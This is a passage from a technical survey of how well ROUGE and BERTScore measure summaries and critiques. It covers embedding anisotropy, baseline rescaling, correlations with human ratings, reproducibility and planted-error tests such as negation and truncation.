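Opposites also occur in similar contexts. Both "strong" and "weak" can complete "the evidence is", so their embeddings are fairly similar. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), summarising earlier research, notes that the top layers of BERT seem to track how related two words are better than how similar they are. "Doctor" and "hospital", for example, are related but have different meanings. A sentence in a critique can therefore score well if it is on the right topic, whatever it says about that topic.

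Averaging makes the problem worse. The earlier candidate, "The experiments do support the main claim", leaves out the reviewer's "not", but the other seven of the eight reference words each have an identical word in the candidate. If these seven pairs have a cosine of 0.95, because the missing "not" changes the context slightly, and the best match for "not" is only 0.60, recall is still 0.91. These cosines are invented, but the published examples are similar. *FinNuE* (2025) reports 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%.

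Greedy matching also doesn't check who did what to whom. If the reference is "the new method beats the baseline" and the candidate is "the baseline beats the new method", every word has an identical counterpart. The score falls only to the extent that the new word order changes the embeddings. This effect is real, and Zhang and colleagues rely on it.

BERTScore is even less able to measure the quality of an argument. Suppose a reviewer wrote "the sample is small, so the estimate is imprecise", and a machine wrote "the sample is small, so the effect is false". The machine's inference is bad because a small sample doesn't show that an effect is absent. But most of its words still match the reviewer's, and BERTScore will pair "effect" and "false" with fairly similar words. It doesn't test whether the second half of the sentence follows from the first.

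### Why raw scores crowd together

A cosine can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but Zhang, Kishore and Wu report in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that BERTScores computed with RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Two unrelated sentences score about 0.83 with this model, so a score of 0.87 is lower than a reader may think.

The main reason is that the embeddings crowd together. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the embeddings of all words occupy a "narrow cone" in almost every layer of three models. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between random words would be 0, and with 1,024 numbers per embedding, few pairs would have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured an average cosine between random tokens of 0.63 to 0.75 from the second layer up in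 the 12-layer version of RoBERTa. BERTScore then keeps only the highest cosine for each token, which raises the scores further.

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the crowding to a few positions in the list of numbers, which they call rogue dimensions. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because both start with 10. Without the first number, the cosine is 0. In the last layer of RoBERTa, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for almost 95% of the average cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five most dominant dimensions, the average fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model they tested.

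Researchers still disagree about what causes the crowding. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, list several candidates, including the training objective and the large differences in how often words occur. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) instead attributes it to self-attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different tokens. Crowding makes BERTScores harder to interpret, but Bernas and colleagues point out that it may not be wholly bad for a language model, since it could reflect a useful simplification of the data.

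### Baseline rescaling

To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues introduced baseline rescaling. They paired up random sentences from a large collection of web pages, at least half a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore of these pairs as the baseline b. A raw score s then becomes:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, a perfect score stays at 1, and a score below the baseline becomes negative. If b is 0.60 in the invented example, the F1 of 0.71 becomes (0.71 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.28. The rescaled score looks much worse, even though the texts haven't changed.

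The adjustment is larger with RoBERTa-large. In a sample on Zhang and colleagues' software page, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. On one set of German-to-English translations, rescaling lowered the average score from 0.9311 to 0.5758. With a baseline this high, rescaling multiplies every difference between two scores by about six, so readers need to know which scale a paper uses to judge whether a gap is large.

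Rescaling cannot make the metric more accurate, because it shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way, leaving the ranking of texts and the correlation with human ratings unchanged. Subtracting a baseline from the final score can correct for a constant that the rogue dimensions add to every cosine, but not for their effect on which tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa, the cosines computed without the three most dominant dimensions explained only 32% of the variation in the original ones.

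Other corrections, which standard BERTScore doesn't use, adjust the embeddings themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel shifted and scaled each dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made the cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. In *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) subtracted the average embedding of a batch of texts and combined this with a modified form of transport matching. They reported state-of-the-art agreement with human ratings on several benchmarks.

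The baseline also matters for critiques because random web sentences have almost nothing in common, while two reviews of different papers share a genre and much of their vocabulary. We should therefore expect a rescaled score well above 0 even when a review has nothing to do with the paper.

### How Zhang and colleagues tested it

The main test used translations from a 2018 competition, with 149 systems and 14 language pairs. For single sentences, BERTScore's F1 agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did for all seven languages translated into English. Its correlation with those judgments ranged from 0.264 for Chinese to 0.550 for German, against 0.178 and 0.415 for BLEU. Kendall's correlation, used here, is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do, minus the share it orders the opposite way. A value of 0.550 therefore means that BERTScore gave the higher score to the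 translation people preferred about 78% of the time, and 0.264 means about 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Across whole systems, the F1's correlation with human ratings was at least 0.988 for six of the seven languages. For Turkish it was 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657, but only five systems had translated from Turkish. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built 10,000 artificial systems, each a random mixture of sentences from the real ones. On these, the correlation for Turkish was 0.760 for the F1 and 0.586 for BLEU. They then drew 100 of the artificial systems at a time and checked whether the metric and the human ratings ranked the same system first. They did in 82% of draws for German but only 14% for Turkish.

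The other tests covered image captions, shortened texts and pairs of questions. The numbers in the first two rows below are correlations with human judgements. The last two rows give the probability that a random pair of paraphrases scores higher than a random pair of sentences with different meanings, so 0.50 is chance.

| Test | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 |
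|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, by system | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Shortened texts, meaning | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary question pairs | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled question pairs | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For the captions, people judged twelve systems, and each system's human score was the share of its captions that were at least as good as a person's. Recall matched the human scores very well, F1 did far worse, and precision was useless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judges cared most about whether a caption mentioned the main objects in the picture, which is a matter of recall. For translation, they recommend F1. Anyone who applies BERTScore to a new kind of text therefore has to find out which of the three scores to trust, and the paper has no evidence on that for critiques.

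The scrambled pairs test whether a metric detects when a change in word order changes the meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York", which uses the same words but means something different. BLEU and ROUGE-L fell almost to chance. BERTScore did clearly better, so its embeddings carry some information about word order, but it still ranked the wrong pair higher about 31% of the time. A version of BERT trained on scrambled examples reached 0.83, but it was a classifier built for the task.

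In the paper's closest test to summarisation, people rated compressed versions of sentences and short paragraphs. Recall agreed best with the ratings of meaning. Precision agreed better than recall with the ratings of grammar, at 0.47 against 0.29. These results are encouraging for a general-purpose metric, but the texts were much shorter than a typical peer review.

### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

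Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran the experiments behind four metrics and reproduced BERTScore's results most closely. On the 2018 translations into English, they obtained an average sentence-level correlation of 0.354, compared with the 0.353 originally reported for the same BERT model. The new and original correlations differed by no more than about 0.003 for any language.

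The newer metrics fared worse. The papers on MoverScore and a later metric, BaryScore, had both claimed to beat BERTScore. When Chen, Belouadi and Eger gave all three the same BERT model, MoverScore and BERTScore tied at 0.718 on the 2017 translations and BaryScore had 0.709. Part of the earlier advantage came from comparisons that understated the rivals' scores. Training the underlying model further on logical relations between sentences seemed to help more than matching words in a cleverer way. The code for the fourth metric, SentSim, read the wrong column of a data file, so the reported results measured agreement with a translation program's own confidence instead of with human ratings. Correcting the error cut SentSim's correlation for English-to-German from 0.484 to 0.062.

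Small changes in settings can alter the results of even a reproducible metric. Chen, Belouadi and Eger tried BERTScore with no stopword removal, which is the normal setting, and with three stopword lists. For translations into English, the standard deviation of the sentence-level correlation with human judgments was on average 7.7% of its mean, and removing stopwords mostly lowered the correlation. For whole translation systems the figure was only 0.3%, because the effects on individual sentences largely cancelled out.

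Software also causes smaller differences in scores. By default, the version of BERTScore in SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit for speech processing, doesn't let words match the special markers at the start and end of a text, while the original program does. Updating the library that supplies the models can also change the score, as can a stray double space in the text if the model is RoBERTa. The original program therefore prints each result with a short code that records the model, the layer, the weighting, the software versions and whether the score is rescaled. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to include this code in their papers.

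## Do the scores agree with people about summaries?

ROUGE and BERTScore agree with human judgments reasonably well when the summarisers differ a lot in quality. They agree much less when the summarisers are similar in quality, and usually less on individual summaries too.

The strength of the agreement also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the scores and the human ratings fall on a straight line, so one terrible system that comes last on both can raise it a lot. Kendall's correlation, which Zhang and colleagues used for translations, uses only their order, so 0.5 means that about 75% of pairs are in the right order. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall correlation of 0.6 may therefore describe equally good metrics.

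### The first tests of ROUGE

Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from the 2001, 2002 and 2003 rounds of the Document Understanding Conferences. For each task, Lin computed Pearson's correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average human coverage scores. With several references and no stemming or stopword removal, the results included:

| Task | Systems | Summaries per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
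|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

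The 2002 results for single documents are about as good as a metric can get. ROUGE agreed less well with people on summaries of several documents. Lin suggests this was partly because the samples were small, and an average over 30 summaries may not be a stable measure of how people rate a system. The results also depended on settings such as stopword removal, which raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 2001 multi-document task from 0.53 to 0.87.

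ROUGE scores agreed better with human scores when the summaries were longer. In 2001, the same number of systems wrote multi-document summaries at each of four lengths, and ROUGE-2's correlation with human scores rose from 0.43 at 50 words to 0.59 at 100, 0.84 at 200 and 0.88 at 400. This is probably because a longer text has more word pairs to count, so accidental matches and misses matter less. Length alone therefore doesn't rule out using ROUGE on a text of several hundred words, at least when the candidate and the reference are supposed to have the same content.

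### New ratings for neural summarisers

By 2020, neural summarisers were much better than the systems at those conferences, and it was unclear whether the old results still applied. Two teams collected new ratings that year, both using CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with bullet-point highlights as the reference summaries.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of 16 systems on 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

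- *coherence*, whether the sentences build on one another;
- *consistency*, whether the article supports every statement;
- *fluency*, the quality of the individual sentences;
- *relevance*, whether the summary selects the important content.

The correlation between the experts' and the crowd workers' ratings was close to zero, so no metric could agree well with both groups. One summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently treating the repetition as a factual problem. Fabbri and colleagues used the experts' ratings after a second round, in which the experts reviewed their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores.

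The Kendall correlations across systems, with eleven references per article, were:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

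ROUGE-1 and BERTScore's F1 each ranked about 71% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts on relevance, the quality closest to what the scores are meant to measure. Both did worse on coherence, unsurprisingly, since neither measures whether one sentence leads to the next. BERTScore's recall did far better than its precision on consistency and fluency, much as it had for image captions.

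The high correlations for consistency are more likely due to copying than to word matching detecting factual errors. Most of these systems took long passages straight from the article, and copied text is rarely false. Fabbri and colleagues also tested the average length of the copied passages, which doesn't depend on the references, and found a correlation of 0.65 with consistency. The correlation for summary length was 0.43, well above that for BERTScore's F1.

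Some comparisons between individual systems were badly wrong. The experts put a 2018 system called Improve-abs last on all four qualities, and they put LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, near the top on all four. Yet Improve-abs had a higher ROUGE-L (37.3 against 36.1 out of 100) and a higher BERTScore (0.383 against 0.374). LEAD-3 scored higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but by less than 0.3 points.

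ROUGE agreed better with people on the other new dataset. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues tested 25 systems on 100 articles in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). They broke each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and four crowd workers per summary marked which facts a reader could infer from it. One reference, about a football match, contained 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6-1". A summary by the neural system BART conveyed seven of them. It also named the stadium, but this didn't count toward its score because the reference didn't mention it.

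On these ratings, ROUGE-2 agreed with people significantly better than every other metric, including BERTScore, both for the 14 systems that write their own sentences and for all 25 systems together. Among the 11 extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

ROUGE probably did better here partly because the crowd workers checked for facts from the reference, so their ratings already measured resemblance to it, like the coverage scores in Lin's tests. Fabbri and colleagues' experts had to judge whether a summary was good for its article. Judging a critique is more like the experts' task, because a critique has no agreed list of facts to cover.

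Bhandari and colleagues also found that a metric's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another. MoverScore was among the best metrics on data from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference, but when it was used to rank the new extractive systems, its Pearson correlation with human judgments was only 0.05. On individual summaries by the same systems, the correlation was 0.74, so individual summaries are not always harder to rank than systems. BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L did moderately well on individual summaries in the new data, but their correlations were negative on the 2009 conference data.

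### How certain are the correlations?

A correlation based on 16 systems and 100 articles could easily have been different with other systems or articles. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) estimated how much it could vary. They drew systems and articles at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation each time. They took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

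The interval for Kendall's correlation between ROUGE-2 and the relevance ratings in *SummEval* ran from −0.09 to 0.84. At the upper end, ROUGE-2 puts 9% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, and at the lower end 54%, which is worse than chance. Deutsch and colleagues think the true correlation is unlikely to be at either extreme. For the 2008 conference, where 58 systems took part, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

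The method was tested by splitting the data in half and checking whether an interval from one half contained the correlation in the other. For one metric on the *SummEval* data, intervals that allowed only the articles to vary contained the correlation 70% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that also allowed the systems to vary did so 98% of the time. A metric's apparent quality therefore depends heavily on which systems are in the test.

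In the same study, BERTScore agreed with ratings of individual summaries significantly better than all the other metrics did, both on *SummEval* and on the 2008 data. When the metrics were used to compare systems, only BERTScore and QAEval, a metric based on answering questions, improved on ROUGE in several settings. But agreement on individual summaries was already low. For ROUGE-1 on *SummEval*, the correlation with ratings was about 0.3 for individual summaries and 0.6 for systems.

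### Why are similar systems so hard to rank?

Researchers rarely need a metric to tell an excellent summariser from a terrible one. They usually want to know whether a new system is slightly better than the last. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points out of 100. The systems in the rating datasets are much further apart, often by five points or more. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recomputed Kendall's correlation using only the pairs of systems that differed by at most 0.5 points:

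| Ratings | ROUGE, all pairs | ROUGE, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* (relevance) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The 16 systems in *SummEval* make 120 pairs, of which about 24 were this close. ROUGE would get a correlation of 0.08 by ordering 13 of the 24 as the experts did and 11 the other way round. In 2013, Rankel and colleagues estimated that ROUGE was wrong about 37% of the time for the best systems at the 2008 to 2011 conferences.

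BERTScore also did worse on close pairs but remained useful, with a correlation on *SummEval* of 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the closest 20%. The 0.77 is much higher than the 0.43 that Fabbri and colleagues reported for BERTScore's F1 with the same experts' relevance ratings. The software, the version of BERTScore and their use of eleven references could all have contributed to the difference, so neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the metric.

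An invented example shows why the size of the gap between two systems matters. Suppose system A's true advantage over system B is 5 ROUGE points, and each summary's score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, caused by accidents of wording such as whether the reference uses "film" or "movie". If we compare one summary from each system, A scores higher only about 64% of the time. If we average over 100 articles, the errors mostly cancel out and A scores higher almost every time. But if A's true advantage is only 0.5 points, A scores higher only about 64% of the time even when we average over 100 articles.

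Averaging over more articles can solve that problem. With random errors of this size, an average over all 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail would almost always reveal a half-point advantage. Deutsch and colleagues confirmed that rankings based on the full test set hardly change from one random sample to another.

Averaging cannot remove an error that always favours the same system. If system A paraphrases more than system B and loses one point on average as a result, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4, but a true lead of 0.5 points becomes a deficit of 0.5. In the second case, testing more articles only increases confidence in the wrong ranking. Papineni and colleagues expected accidents of wording to cancel out, but they don't if one system paraphrases more than another.

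Bhandari and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They repeated their tests on smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. Among systems that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human judgments at every group size. Among extractive systems, all three common ROUGE scores agreed better with human judgments as the group shrank. When the group contained both kinds, every metric agreed less well, and some correlations became negative. Extractive systems keep the article's wording and the others often change it, so a score that is sensitive to wording could easily favour one kind over the other. There were too few systems for a significance test, so the pattern is only suggestive.

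Unreliable human ratings may also lower the agreement. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems by human ratings on two random samples of about 100 articles, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was only 0.80 to 0.85. If people cannot reliably tell two systems apart, we can't expect any metric to agree with them. Deutsch and colleagues therefore call their figures for close pairs the best available estimates and warn against firm conclusions.

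They still see some use for ROUGE. Large gaps in ROUGE usually reflect a difference in quality, so if scores keep rising for years, the systems have probably improved, even if many of the half-point gains along the way didn't reflect better summaries. ROUGE can therefore help a research field track its progress over years, but it doesn't help someone choose between two current systems with close scores.

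### GPT-3 and the quality of the references

Most of the earlier worries about reference-based scores had been about systems of similar quality. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, by Goyal, Li and Durrett (2023), found that people preferred the news summaries written by GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, but the scores ranked them below those of older summarisers.

How the systems learned to summarise helps to explain this. A summariser trained on CNN/DailyMail learns to imitate the length, style and choice of facts of the references, which raises its ROUGE and BERTScore. GPT-3 worked from a short instruction, so its summaries were less likely to resemble CNN highlights.

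The references were also not very good. Fabbri and colleagues had asked their experts to rate them alongside the machine summaries, without GPT-3, and the references did worse than the best systems on every quality:

| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences (LEAD-3) | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
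| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

Many references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, which made them less coherent. Some included links to other articles or click-bait, such as "click here for the latest Manchester United news". The experts treated this material as unsupported or irrelevant. Leaving it out would make a summary better for readers but slightly less similar to the reference.

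A low score is therefore harder to interpret. When systems were clearly worse than the human writers, moving closer to the reference usually meant improving, but a system that already writes better summaries than the reference may have to get worse to come closer to it. Better references would help, though they would have to be at least as good as the system's summaries, and each would still represent only one way of summarising the article.

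*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the GPT-3 result to support the broader claim that summaries by large language models often get lower ROUGE scores even though their language is better.

### Long documents in 2026

*LongSumEval* evaluates summaries without reference summaries. To measure coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document, and the score is the share that can be answered from the summary. To measure consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions with answers based on the summary, then answers the same questions from the document and compares the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method against human ratings from seven datasets, including research papers, government reports and patents.

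On *SummEval*, the metric from Nguyen and colleagues had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with the consistency ratings, compared with 0.57 for the best of three older question-answering metrics. They describe ROUGE and BERTScore as weak, but they rely on earlier work for this and did not compare their metric with either score. Fabbri and colleagues had already obtained 0.71 for consistency with ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ROUGE-3 had eleven references per article and probably benefited from the copying in the summaries. But it does suggest that a new metric should beat the old ones on the same data before anyone calls it an improvement.

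ROUGE is also useful inside *LongSumEval*, which checks whether answers from the summary match answers from the document. Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways to compare the answers. With the larger of their two language models, ROUGE-1 gave a correlation of 0.67 on *SummEval*, while the cosine similarity of embeddings gave 0.33. On research papers, the figures were 0.46 and 0.18. This makes sense because there are few ways to write a date or a name, so exact matching misses few correct answers, while embeddings may treat two different dates as nearly the same.

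On government reports, the new method's correlation with the consistency ratings was never above 0.27, whichever way it compared answers. The test covered only 17 reports and 12 systems, so the estimate is rough. Human evaluators also judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything important in the document, so a summary could answer every question and still leave out a major point.

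Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, tested ROUGE and BERTScore on summaries of 500 annual reports by London-listed companies. Such reports average about 80 pages. The study has no human ratings, so it can show only whether the metrics agree with one another.

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore rank the systems similarly. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 systems and baselines, they put 68 in the same order, and both rank T5, a neural summariser, first. But across T5's summaries of the different reports, Zmandar and colleagues found no correlation between BERTScore and any version of ROUGE. So at most one of the two can closely track the quality of these individual summaries, and without human ratings we can't tell which, if either, does.

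There is some reason to favour ROUGE on this dataset. Exact matching suits the task because the references are sections taken directly from the reports, such as the letter to shareholders, and the best systems also copy long passages. When Zmandar and colleagues damaged the summaries by dropping, swapping or replacing words, ROUGE-2 scored the intact version higher at least 96% of the time, while BERTScore did so 61% to 67% of the time.

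Zmandar and colleagues also propose a new metric, BRUGEscore, the harmonic mean of ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. Their conclusion that it outperforms ROUGE is premature. T5's ROUGE-2 of 0.374 and BERTScore of 0.910 combine to a BRUGEscore of 0.530, but the two metrics are on different scales, so a BRUGEscore higher than the ROUGE-2 doesn't show that BRUGEscore is the better metric. They still need their planned human evaluation to test whether it agrees with readers better than ROUGE does.

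## Which errors of meaning and language do the scores miss?

ROUGE and BERTScore usually fall when someone damages a text, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how serious the damage is. A harmless synonym can lower a score as much as a word that reverses the meaning, and cutting off the end of a summary can raise it.

Most of the evidence comes from planted-error tests. A researcher adds one kind of error to a good text and scores both versions against the same reference, so any difference in the score comes from the error. Correlations with human ratings can't isolate a cause this way, because a bad summary usually has several faults at once.

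### What counts as passing the test?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, planted errors in news summaries, translations and passages from Wikipedia. For the summaries, they used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles that each had eleven human summaries. The original summary served as the candidate and the other ten as references. Ten of their 18 error types damage fluency, for example by dropping words such as "the" or repeating words. The other eight damage content or logic, for example by negating sentences or swapping names. A metric passed the test for an error type only if its average score kept falling as they added more of that error.

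ROUGE and BERTScore passed most of these tests on summaries. Both failed on truncation, and altered punctuation didn't reliably lower ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. This is unsurprising, because ROUGE programs usually discard punctuation. But a metric passes even if each negated sentence lowers the average by only 0.001.

A stricter test asks whether the score falls as far as people think it should. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked 15 raters how badly each of 34 kinds of change harmed a text, from 0 to 10. They put the human scores h and the metric's scores f on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text p and its altered version p′, they then computed:

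$$s = \big(h(p') - h(p)\big) - \big(f(p') - f(p)\big)$$

If people lower their score by 0.8 and the metric falls by 0.1, s is −0.7. A value of 0 means the metric falls by as much as people's scores do.

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out a weakness in this measure. A metric that uses only a narrow part of its scale will show small drops whatever the error. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so hardly any error could lower one by 0.8. Comparing the drop from a serious error with the drop from a harmless change is more informative, since both are on the same scale. ROUGE and BERTScore do worst on this comparison.

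### Negation and opposites

ROUGE treats all unmatched words alike, so anyone can work out its response by hand. Suppose the reference is "The evidence for the second claim is weak":

| Candidate | Meaning | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence for the second claim is thin | same | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| The evidence for the second claim is strong | opposite | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| The evidence for the second claim is not weak | opposite | 0.94 | 0.80 |
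| The evidence for the third claim is weak | wrong claim | 0.88 | 0.71 |

ROUGE cannot separate "thin" from "strong". ROUGE-1 even prefers "not weak" to "thin", because every word of the reference still has a match.

BERTScore could do better in principle, but in practice the difference is small. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested it on sentences from 100 restaurant reviews, which are short critiques. They made a harmless one-word change in one version and a one-word change that reversed the sentiment in another. The average scores of the two versions differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on each of the three metrics. With the reference "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza", replacing "crusted" with "layer" gave a BERTScore of 0.90, and replacing "best" with "worst" gave 0.86. BERTScore ranked the two correctly, but the scores differ by only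 0.04 even though "worst" reverses the sentiment. It did give much lower scores to versions that made no sense.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, planted errors in the reference instead of the candidate. Exchanging the two texts only exchanges precision and recall, so BERTScore's F1 stays the same and the results should apply to candidates too. For translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, the average drops in BERTScore were:

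| Change to the reference | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.094 |
| Neighbouring passage in place of the right one | 0.066 |
| Same passage in a third language | 0.060 |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0.023 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.011 |

BERTScore rose in only 5% of the negation cases, so a negation nearly always lowers the score, but only very slightly. Typing errors lowered it more, partly because they affected between 30% and 90% of the text, while a negation changes a word or two. The amount of text changed can't explain why typing errors also lowered the score more than putting an entirely different passage in the reference.

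The weakness probably comes from the underlying language model. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which BERT completed "a sparrow is a ..." and "a sparrow is not a ..." with the same category word. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that negation affected BERTScore more in Tamil and Telugu than in the other Indian languages it covered.

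Training can make a metric more sensitive to negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh retrained a small version of BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings, on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of them negations or paraphrases. They tested it on *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 31,000 English translations with one planted error each. On DEMETR's sensitivity measure, the retrained metric scored 0.93 for negation, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20, but only 0.05 for shuffled words, compared with 0.46. The model's small size, rather than the retraining, may explain the low score on shuffled words, but fixing one kind of error doesn't guarantee a good metric overall.

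### Names, numbers and roles

Sai and colleagues found that BERTScore was also far less sensitive than people to changed names and numbers. Karpinska and colleagues describe it as relatively insensitive to changes of gender, such as "she" for "he". They also found that metrics sometimes fail to distinguish a wrong number or gender from a minor slip such as a missing full stop.

The tests by He and colleagues are more favourable to BERTScore. When they exchanged names, nouns or verbs within a summary, the average score fell as it should. But an average can hide individual failures, so they also wrote a program that tried deleting or replacing each word of a translation and kept whichever change lowered BERTScore least. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" in one sentence raised the score by 0.28%, and changing "He thinks" to "They thinks" in another raised it by 0.17%. Across the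 whole dataset, BERTScore penalised the same substitutions, so they are a problem mainly for someone who wants to grade a single text.

In the strangest result on names, Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references and found that BERTScore rose in 95% of cases, by 0.037 on average. They conclude that metrics fail to detect wrong names. That may not fully explain the result, because chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, rose by 43 points out of 100, and swapping in wrong names could hardly produce so many new matches. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote the altered references, which probably resembled the translations in other ways too.

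When a sentence reverses who did what to whom, ROUGE-1 doesn't change, while ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fall. BERTScore doesn't reliably fall, as Zhang and colleagues' scrambled question pairs showed.

### Unsupported claims

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a generated critique only with the reference, not with the work it discusses, so they cannot distinguish an invented fault from a real one that the human reviewer overlooked.

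The scores do react to added text. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell consistently as more unrelated sentences were added to summaries. This is a strength, and in the same paper several newer metrics that supposedly measure content were the least reliable at detecting obviously off-topic material. But ROUGE would also have fallen if the added sentences had been relevant and their words had not matched the reference. Suppose a 100-word review has 40 matching words in a 100-word reference, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40. Adding 20 unmatched words lowers it to 0.36, whether they describe an invented flaw in the statistics or a real one.

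BERTScore has the same problem in a milder form, because each added word still earns partial credit. When Kim and colleagues added an extra passage from the same document, BERTScore fell by only 0.023.

### Texts that stop too early

He et al. removed more and more words from the end of each summary, which left broken sentences and lost information. BERTScore's recall fell, but its precision rose and its F1 did not fall. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did not fall either. They suggest that summaries of the same article tend to agree at the beginning and diverge later, so the removed words were the least likely to match.

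For ROUGE-N, a little algebra gives the exact condition. F1 is 2M/T, for M matches and T n-grams in the two texts together. If the missing ending had k n-grams, of which m matched, the new F1 is 2(M − m)/(T − k). This is higher than before whenever

$$\frac{m}{k} < \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When F1 is 0.50, cutting the candidate's ending raises the score if fewer than a quarter of the words removed match the reference. All the metrics passed the truncation test on single-sentence translations, but those candidates differed from their references by only a few words, so almost every word removed was a match.

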